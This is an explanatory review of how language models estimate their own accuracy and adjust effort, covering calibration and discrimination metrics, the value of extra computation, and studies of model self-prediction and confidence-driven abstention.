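# Self-monitoring and adaptive effort in language models

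## What monitoring and control mean in a language model

In a language model, monitoring is the model's assessment of its own work, in the simplest case an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Control is the use of that assessment to decide whether to answer, abstain, continue, retry or stop. People do both without much thought, as when a student in an exam rechecks a doubtful result or moves on after twenty minutes without progress on a question. Language models can do parts of this, but a model that estimates its own accuracy well does not automatically work harder where those estimates are low. Much of the research in this field is about getting models to act on their estimates.

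### Tokens, traces and answers a program can check

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, basing each on all the text so far. Companies that sell access usually charge by the token, so output length is a rough measure of cost.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace (or "chain of thought" in many papers), can be long. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured a small open model that wrote 2,857 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems of medium difficulty, and 10,570 on AIME, a much harder contest. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a request, as opposed to training the model. A longer trace uses more of it, as does having the model attempt the same problem several times and picking one of the answers.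 Many commercial models have an effort level, a setting such as low, medium or high that changes how much the model reasons and acts.

Much of the skill in those traces comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can do the scoring, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. Any test, program or model that checks a finished answer is called a verifier. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave its reasoning model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

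Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and gets two right. If a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. Wen and colleagues train with a method of this kind, which doesn't require anyone to grade the individual steps.

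A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores both the length of an attempt and the accuracy of the model's confidence. An attempt that reaches the right answer in 500 tokens earns the same 1 as one that takes 15,000, and the model never has to state how confident it is. Training may still make the model more concise or better calibrated as a side effect, but developers who want a particular habit usually add it to the reward. Wen and colleagues, for example, give a bonus for shorter work, but only among attempts that got the answer right.

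### The Nelson–Narens framework

The terms monitoring and control come from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, used them to describe how people manage their own memories, for example how a student preparing for an exam decides which facts need more study. They divided the process into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or ends the object level's work. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

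Monitoring can occur without control, as when someone listens without speaking. Nelson and Narens likened this case to a spy, or to a time traveller who may not alter history. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark of self-monitoring, starts from this separation between monitoring and control. A language model that puts its confidence in an answer at 0.3 and submits it anyway has monitoring without control. The reverse case is a program that gives every question three attempts, regardless of how the first one went.

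Connecting monitoring to control is not enough if the monitoring is inaccurate. In one study that Nelson and Narens review, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. Control worked as intended, because the students stopped studying when they felt sure, but their monitoring made them feel sure far too early.

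For that reason, Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data to test for distortions, instead of assuming the reports were accurate. The same caution applies to a model's confidence, which is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. The model may state this number, or someone may read it from the model's outputs or internal activity. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 0.6 for every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

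The meta level is harder to locate in a language model than in a person. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that psychologists usually trace human confidence to a second assessment of the representations behind a decision, and that a language model may not form such an assessment unless prompted to. Builders can supply one by asking the same model a further question about its own work, training a small add-on that reads the model's internal activity, or having a second model read the trace as it grows, as MetaCtrl does. They can also put the logic in a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), the software around a model that controls what it is asked, in what order, and with which tools. A plugin is a package of instructions, tools or automatic checks that a user adds to an existing agent program. Such software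 can follow a policy called escalation, which starts at a low effort level and retries at a higher one only after a check fails.

Researchers call all of this "metacognition". Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found that the term has no agreed definition and that many papers apply it to a model simply revising its output.

### A judgment before solving and a judgment after

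Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, prompt a model to assess itself before and after it solves a problem. Before solving, the model reads the problem and gives a feeling of knowing: a score from 0 (no idea) to 1 (very confident), a label for the subject area, and a short reason, such as unfamiliar notation. The prompt forbids any calculation or partial answer so that the score reflects only a first impression. The model then solves the problem and, in the same output, gives a judgment of learning: a score from 0 (pure guess) to 1 (certain the answer is correct), again with a reason. Cao and colleagues require the reason because they found that it keeps the score from settling at a default such as 0.8.

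Both terms have changed from their original meanings. For Nelson and Narens, a feeling of knowing is about something a person cannot recall at the moment. For example, someone may be unable to name the capital of Finland but feel sure of recognising it in a list. A judgment of learning is a prediction about a future test on material the person can recall now. Papers on language models use the term for something closer to Nelson and Narens's confidence judgment, which is about an answer already given. The meaning of "feeling of knowing" has changed less, since Nelson and Narens also described a very fast version that comes before any search of memory, like a quiz-show contestant's decision to hit the buzzer.

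The early judgment takes little compute and comes in time to affect how much effort the first attempt gets. The later judgment is based on an actual attempt. Neither directly measures whether further work would help, which a sensible decision about effort depends on.

### When more computation is worth its cost

A system should stop reasoning and act when no further computation has a positive expected value. This rule is older than language models. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of computation as the improvement expected from more reasoning, minus a penalty for the time and resources it uses. They credited I. J. Good with introducing the approach to machine intelligence in the 1960s. Their example was a program advising on a 75-year-old patient in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. More calculation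 would improve the estimate of how likely she is to be in respiratory failure, but if she is, delay makes treatment less useful. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's later version of the idea to language models, treating the tokens of the reasoning trace as the computations.

For a question with a right answer, the rule fits on one line:

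*Continue if (chance of being right after more work − chance now) × value of a right answer > cost of the work.*

Let 2,000 more tokens cost $0.03 and a right answer be worth $1.

| Problem | Chance now | Chance after 2,000 more tokens | Value of the gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly settled | 0.90 | 0.92 | $0.02 | $0.03 | Stop |
| Hard but solvable | 0.40 | 0.55 | $0.15 | $0.03 | Continue |
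| Hopeless | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0.00 | $0.03 | Stop |

At these prices the break-even point is a gain of three percentage points. It falls as a right answer becomes more valuable. If a right answer were worth $100, even the step from 0.90 to 0.92 would be worth $2, and the system should clearly continue. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) combines price and value into a single number, the gain in accuracy that justifies one more token. In the example above, that number is 0.000015. This is not unusual, since the nonzero values used to train the paper's controllers for one model ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

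The hopeless problem has the lowest confidence in the table, so a system that worked harder whenever confidence was low would keep generating tokens for it indefinitely. Low confidence shows that there is room for improvement, but 2,000 tokens may not bring any. The system should stop working on the problem and either abstain or hand it to a person or a stronger model, since its answer is probably wrong.

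Ehab and colleagues raise a related objection to systems that stop once confidence passes a fixed threshold. Suppose confidence is 0.40 on each of two problems, and another 2,000 tokens would raise it to 0.55 on one and leave it unchanged on the other. A threshold has to treat the two alike, so the system either stops on both and gains nothing, or continues on both and gains $0.15 for $0.06. A system that could tell them apart would gain the same $0.15 for $0.03. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best policy can beat the best threshold by any factor, even if the confidence is exactly right. But the proof needs only one specially built problem for each factor, so it doesn't show how much a threshold loses on ordinary questions.

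Looking only one step ahead can also mislead. Suppose the next 2,000 tokens would raise the chance of solving a problem from 0.40 to 0.41, because the model is still setting up the equations, and the 2,000 after that would raise it to 0.60. The first step fails the test on its own, but the two steps together gain $0.20 for $0.06. The "chance after more work" should therefore be the chance under the best plan from here on, and the cost should be that of the whole plan. Ehab and colleagues write their rule in that form.

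All this requires a forecast, which is harder to get than a confidence score. People seem to use their rate of progress as a substitute. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people stop studying an item when they sense their learning rate falling toward zero, whatever level they have reached, and reported eight experiments supporting their wider model. On the older view, people study until they reach a target level, so they would "labor in vain" on anything unlearnable. A controller could use rate of progress too, by checking at intervals whether the model's confidence is still rising, but it would stop too soon on the slow-starting problem above.

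Cao and colleagues considered another stand-in, which multiplies the feeling of knowing by one minus the judgment of learning. The product is large when a problem looked solvable but the attempt went badly. For example, a feeling of knowing of 0.8 and a judgment of learning of 0.3 give 0.56, while a hopeless problem that scores 0.05 on both gives about 0.05. They instead chose a rule fitted to each model, because models differ in how they use the scale from 0 to 1.

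### Overthinking and underthinking

Wen and colleagues define overthinking as continuing after further work is no longer worth its cost, and underthinking as stopping while it still is. Typical cases are using too many tokens on an easy problem and too few on a hard but solvable one. In the table above, using 2,000 unneeded tokens on the nearly settled problem loses a net cent, while stopping early on the solvable one forgoes 12 cents. Overthinking therefore loses more in total when there are more than twelve such easy questions for each hard one.

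Overthinking can lower accuracy as well as waste money, since a model sometimes abandons a correct solution as it keeps reasoning. When many questions share a fixed token budget, overthinking the easy ones can also leave too few tokens for the hard ones. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this setting.

Labelling problems as easy or hard in advance solves only part of this, because the effort a problem needs depends on which model is solving it. De Sabbata and colleagues tested two of Meta's Llama models with and without written reasoning. About 250 tokens of reasoning raised the average score of the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from 45.8 to 56.4. About 260 tokens raised the score of the smaller model, which has 3 billion, from 33.5 to 34.8, a difference within the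 margin of error. The effort needed also changes as the model works. It may need a long search at first and almost no further reasoning once it has found a promising approach. The length of a model's reasoning does not reliably match the effort needed, and Cao and colleagues found no consistent tendency across nine models to reason longer when confidence was low.

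## Measuring whether a model knows when it is right

Before a developer uses a model's confidence to decide how much work the model does, someone should check how well that confidence predicts whether its answers are right. The basic test needs only a set of problems with known answers and some arithmetic.

1. Collect at least several hundred problems whose answers a program or a person can check, as close as possible to the work the system will do. They should be hard enough that the model gets a good share wrong, because the scores compare right answers with wrong ones.
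2. Have the model answer every problem, and record a confidence for each answer. Keep the prompt, the effort level and the sampling settings fixed.
3. Grade the answers, then check a sample of the grades by hand.
4. Score the confidence. If there are prompts or thresholds to choose, choose them on one part of the problems and report scores on the rest.
5. Repeat the test on a different kind of task without adjusting anything.

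In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before proposing an answer. The predictions were good and partly carried over to other tasks, but they were less well calibrated on new tasks.

A reasoning model asked to forecast its success before it starts a problem may solve the problem first, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) documents. The forecast then describes a finished attempt, and the model has already done the work the forecast was meant to save. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, avoided this on short tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero.

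### Where the confidence comes from

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some companies return these probabilities along with the answer. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.88 when the average is converted back to a probability. This measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer in unusual words can score low. P(True), a variant from the Anthropic paper, partly avoids this problem. The model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the probability of the token "true" becomes the confidence.

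Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simpler than reading its token probabilities, works with any model, and uses a few tokens. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for the opposite in models trained on human feedback, which includes practically every popular model. Because the evidence conflicts, a developer with access to both methods would do well to test both.

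Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten attempts give the same result, the confidence is 0.7. Steyvers and Peters note that one theory of human confidence is similar, with certainty coming from the consistency of the candidate answers a person generates internally. The method needs only the model's answers, but ten attempts take ten times as much compute as one, and a model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. Free-text answers also require a way to judge whether two different wordings mean the same thing.

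Finally, a developer can train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, using examples already marked right or wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's weights, so outside users of closed commercial models can't do it. Once trained, these classifiers take little compute to run, so some systems use them to stop reasoning midway, as a later section covers.

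| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Almost none, or one short call for P(True) | Sensitive to wording |
| Stated number | Any model | A few tokens | Bunches on a few round values |
| Agreement among samples | Any model | One full attempt per sample | Repeated mistakes look like certainty |
| Classifier on activations | Model weights and graded examples | Almost none after training | May fail on unfamiliar tasks |

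### Three scores and a worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets four of them right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

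*ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|*

The gap is 0.1 in the first group (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.2 in the second (0.6 against 0.4). Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, where 0 is a perfect score.

The Brier score needs no groups. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract that from the confidence, square the difference, and average over all the answers. Each right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better. (The Brier score also rewards honest reporting, which makes it useful in training; the proof comes with the training methods.)

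AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 pairs the right answer is at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.6, and another 10 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

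The three scores can disagree sharply. Keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence attached to them:

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Assigning a confidence of 0.6 to every answer gives a perfect ECE because 60% of the answers are correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The original confidence scores have a worse ECE, yet accepting only the answers scored 0.9 raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. A developer who picks the model with the lowest ECE could easily pick one whose scores are less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

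The last row shows that poor calibration is often easy to repair. With enough graded answers, a developer can find that answers given 0.9 confidence are right 80% of the time and those given 0.6 are right 40% of the time, and relabel them 0.8 and 0.4. The ECE drops to zero, but the AUROC doesn't change because the answers stay in the same order. Relabelling that keeps the order can't improve discrimination, which requires a better source of confidence or a better model.

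The Brier score (lower is better) reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them. Reporting the overall accuracy of 0.6 as the confidence for every answer would score 0.24. The original confidence reduces that by 0.04 because it separates better answers from worse ones, but its miscalibration adds 0.025, giving 0.225.

### Meta-d′ and the difficulty of the task

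AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the model is no better at monitoring. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a judgment about noisy evidence.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as labelling a sentence positive or negative. In the theory, each sentence produces some amount of evidence, a point on a line. Positive sentences scatter around one centre and negative sentences around another, both in the shape of a bell curve. The model's answer depends on which side of a cut-off the point lies, and its confidence ideally depends on how far from the cut-off the point is. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′:

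*d′ = z(share of positive sentences labelled positive) − z(share of negative sentences labelled positive)*

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Shares of 84% and 16% convert to about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

When the centres are far apart, nearly all the mistakes lie just over the cut-off, where confidence is low, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well without any special skill at monitoring. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a perfect monitor with no bias toward either answer has an AUROC of about 0.66 on a task where accuracy is 69%, and about 0.80 where accuracy is 84%. Someone comparing only the two AUROCs would mistake the effect of higher accuracy for better monitoring.

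Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect monitor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, the fraction of the available evidence that the ratings reflect. If d′ is 2 and the ratings look like those of a perfect monitor with a d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75. The ratio can exceed 1 when the ratings reflect something the answer did not, such as further thought after answering.

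Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings lost some of the evidence in every case. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either of the other models, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to be conclusive, so it may have been no better at knowing when it had failed. The paper also warns that researchers have recently disputed whether the M-ratio completely removes the effect of difficulty.

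The M-ratio is popular, but it requires a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli used it on open-ended trivia in an early version of his paper and later withdrew that analysis. An open-ended question has no second alternative from which to calculate d′. If a researcher calculates d′ from confidence and correctness instead, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of numbers, and their ratio ends up near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness, measured in bits, that the model's confidence removes. In the ten-answer example, that share is about 13%. On trivia questions, it ranged from 15% to 30% across the four small open models he tested, and it ranked them in the same order as AUROC. For open-ended work, AUROC on a shared set of problems is probably enough if the models have similar accuracy.

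### How well models predict their own success

The newest models in the studies below are several releases old, so the particular scores will date faster than the methods.

In the first of three experiments by Barkan and colleagues, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting any of them. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception, as its more capable models were both better calibrated and better at telling the problems apart. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC, which measures the second ability, than several Llama and GPT models.

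The second experiment added money. A model was offered nine work contracts in a row, each for one programming problem, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each accepted problem it solved and lost $1 for each it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfectly predicting its own success would earn the model 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before deciding on the next. Over 512 sequences, GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose.

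Sonnet became more selective over those nine contracts, which let it profit from its existing ability to rank problems. Its AUROC did not improve. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so most of their losses came from estimates that were too high.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the model learned more about the repair. Only four of the ten configurations had clearly better discrimination after submitting than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident over time. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which helped at first, but it also rose slowly on repairs that would fail. Reasoning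 models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. These results are a reason for agent developers to test confidence at the point in a task where the system will use it, since a good score at the first step is weak evidence of a good score at step 40.

Long reasoning may even impair self-assessment. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha and colleagues ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Reasoning ability rose reliably with model size, but discrimination did not, and in some series the smallest models discriminated best. They attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning traces, which raise accuracy but make it harder for the model to evaluate the result. Small models trained on the traces of large ones acquired the same impairment.

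This finding conflicts with the older view, summarised by Steyvers and Peters, that larger and more sophisticated models tend to be better at both calibration and discrimination. The papers they cite for it predate today's reasoning models, which may explain part of the conflict. But Liu and colleagues note that Sha's experiments used only digit-manipulation tasks, so it's too early to say that long reasoning harms self-assessment in general. A developer can easily check by scoring the same model's confidence on the same problems at low and high effort levels.

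### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask for. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models complete 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding to reading other people's emotions. After each answer the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort the problem took, how able it was to do it, and how pleasant it was. (This "effort" is the model's own rating and has nothing to do with the effort level a user sets.)

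Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. For closed commercial models, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUROC on standard tasks and 6.7 points on hard ones. For open models, the gains were 8.4 and 8.9 points. These figures compare confidence with whichever rating turned out best, so a developer who chooses effort in advance should expect a somewhat smaller gain. Effort ratings were also less prone to optimism. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals added almost nothing.

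Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recall. This may be because a model either retrieves a fact or doesn't, and a wrong answer takes no more work than a right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then tested whether these ratings helped a model decide when to abstain. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. That rose to 35.2% when the prompt had it reflect on its confidence first, and to 39.4% when it reflected on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best, even though its ratings before answering were informative.

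### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

A model could get a respectable AUROC without any information about its own abilities. If it has learned that questions about obscure treaties are hard for everyone, it can report low confidence on them, and that low confidence will usually be warranted. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that models agreed on which questions were hard in factual tasks. After accounting for that agreement, the study found no sign that any model could identify its own particular strengths.

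Bhattacharyya and colleagues, however, have some evidence that effort ratings depend on more than the question. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings kept most of their predictive value after adjustment for difficulty scores from an outside source. They rightly treat this evidence as preliminary, since a model might instead have learned from its training text that models like it find such questions easy.

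Confidence that reflects only how hard a question is for models in general is enough to send hard questions to a higher effort level, but choosing between two models requires knowing where one succeeds and the other fails. Whether model A's confidence contains this model-specific information can be tested by using model B's confidence to predict A's mistakes. If B's confidence predicts them as well as A's own does, then A's confidence contains little information about A in particular.

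### The comparison with people

Steyvers and Peters report that, on the same tasks, people and language models both tend toward overconfidence and can be similarly good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Liu and colleagues mention experiments in which commercial models did better than people, for instance at judging which of their predictions about American football games would come true, but caution that such experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. They also say that people adjust their confidence after seeing how they did on a task, while models struggle to.

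Even when a model's scores are similar to a person's, users may not be able to read its confidence the way they would read a colleague's. Steyvers and Peters point out that people rely heavily on phrases like "I'm not sure" to judge confidence, and that models rarely use them, possibly because the people who rate answers during training prefer ones without hedges. Non-experts can also take the length of an answer as a sign of quality. A slow reply, which would suggest doubt in a colleague, may only reflect a model's settings.

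### How the scores mislead

The most common mistake is testing on too few problems. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, with a measured AUROC of 0.75. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85, which is wide enough to hide most of the differences between competing models. With 1,000 problems, it narrows to between 0.72 and 0.78. Precision also depends on having enough of both right and wrong answers, and a model with 95% accuracy gets only five of 100 problems wrong. Cao and colleagues used 100 problems to diagnose nine models, which is enough to show a broad trend in each but not to rank them precisely.

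Chance also inflates ECE in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8, the share that is correct will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.1. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so they don't cancel out.

Grading errors can distort results more than a small sample can. Cacioli's study covered 224,000 answers, and its early versions reported that the least accurate model, a Mistral model, had the most informative confidence. He then checked the automatic grader against 1,200 human judgments and found that it had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's. The grader often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. After he corrected the grading, the Mistral model gained 13.3 points of accuracy and fell from first to third of four on how informative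 its confidence was. The inverse relation between accuracy and informative confidence disappeared on one of his two datasets and weakened on the other. He still estimates that 18.4% of the answers his improved grader marks wrong are correct.

Averages across subjects can mislead. Even after the correction, confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. In Google's Gemma 2, it removed 27.5% of the uncertainty on popular culture but only 7.9% on science. A confidence threshold chosen on mixed trivia would therefore work much less well for a user who asks mostly about chemistry.

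Thresholds don't transfer between models either. Dai and Wang (2026, *Beyond 0–100*) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 most often gave a confidence of 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro most often gave 100, and was right 79% of the time when it did. A rule that accepts answers with a confidence of 97 or above would reject GPT-5.2's answers at 95 and accept Gemini's at 100, which are less reliable.

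The same study shows that stated confidence bunches heavily at a few values. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of all its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers available. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of questions. About a fifth of those answers were wrong, and these made up roughly two thirds of all its mistakes. No confidence threshold can separate them from the correct answers that also got 100. Bunching also leaves most of the groups in an ECE calculation empty or nearly empty, so the result depends on where the group boundaries are set.

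Dai and Wang found a partial remedy in asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20. Every model did better on that scale than on the usual one, but the gains were small. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92, and Gemini's from 1.42 to 1.52. They also report M-ratios, but Cacioli's objection applies to those because the questions were not choices between two alternatives. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60, to spread out the high values, left the ratings clustered near the top. Where mistakes have serious consequences, adding token probabilities or a few repeated samples is probably better than adjusting the scale further.

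## Testing whether a model acts on its confidence

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its confidence by recording that confidence, giving the model a choice, and comparing the two. A correlation alone is not enough, because the difficulty of the question could affect both. Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's confidence while keeping the question the same, or changing how sure the instructions require it to be, and checking whether its choice changes.

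In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied all these tests to the decision to answer a question or abstain.

### An abstention experiment in four phases

In the first phase, the models could not abstain. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model's confidence was the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, each model received its own answer and rated the chance that it was correct, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

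The order of measurement and choice matters because confidence measured after a choice can result from that choice. When Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence again after telling it how sure it had to be, the new figures already reflected the instruction.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt pushed the models toward it by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic model to each model's choices:

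*Probability of abstaining = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × ease)*

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and ease is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. For Gemma, the fitted values are 2.692, −5.575 and −0.837. On a question of average ease (0.66), Gemma would abstain 74% of the time at a confidence of 0.2 and 23% of the time at 0.6. It would be equally likely to abstain or answer at a confidence of 0.38. This implied threshold describes Gemma's behaviour, though nobody gave it to the model.

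| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right / wrong / abstained when it could abstain | Right among those answered | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% / 13.4% / 56.6% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% / 31.2% / 27.2% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% / 4.2% / 82.0% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% / 16.1% / 43.8% | 71% | 68% |

(The fourth column follows from the third. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, which don't match its own counts.)

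GPT-4o's threshold is the least certain of the four. A version with confidence alone has coefficients of 2.746 and −4.871, which give a threshold of 56%. The 77% comes from a version that also includes ease. Adding ease barely improved the fit, so it's odd that the threshold changed so much.

Confidence was still by far the best predictor of GPT-4o's choices. Its standardised effect was 0.99, about ten times that of question ease, how readily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or any feature of the question's wording. A 0.1 rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But confidence alone left much of the behaviour unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

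GPT-4o also gained little by abstaining. Abstaining on 566 of 1,000 questions changed its results from 637 right and 363 wrong to 300 right and 134 wrong. Abstaining on the same number at random would have left about 276 right and 158 wrong, so choosing which questions to skip gained it only about 24 right answers. The AUROC of its confidence on these questions was 0.746 (the main text gives 0.90, apparently for the calibration questions). If the scores follow the usual bell curves, answering only the 434 questions it was most confident about would have given an accuracy of about 80%, compared with the 69% it achieved.

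The third phase changed the confidence directly. This requires access to a model's activations, so Kumaran and colleagues used only Gemma. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations on a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of the 500 new questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

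This is good evidence that the altered activations control abstention, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence in the answer. The two groups of questions also differed in the probability Gemma gave to abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), so the difference in activations between them may partly reflect an inclination to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so that movement is almost the same as abstaining less. A cleaner test would calculate the difference using activations from the first phase, when Gemma had no abstain option.

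In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to answer only if it was more than a given percentage confident, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence mattered about as much as the threshold did (standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03). None of the models followed the rule exactly. A model with a confidence of 80% should start abstaining when the threshold passes 80, but GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46, Gemma at 54, Qwen at 67 and DeepSeek at 76. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 80% sure" into a prompt should therefore test how the model responds, and probably adjust the number.

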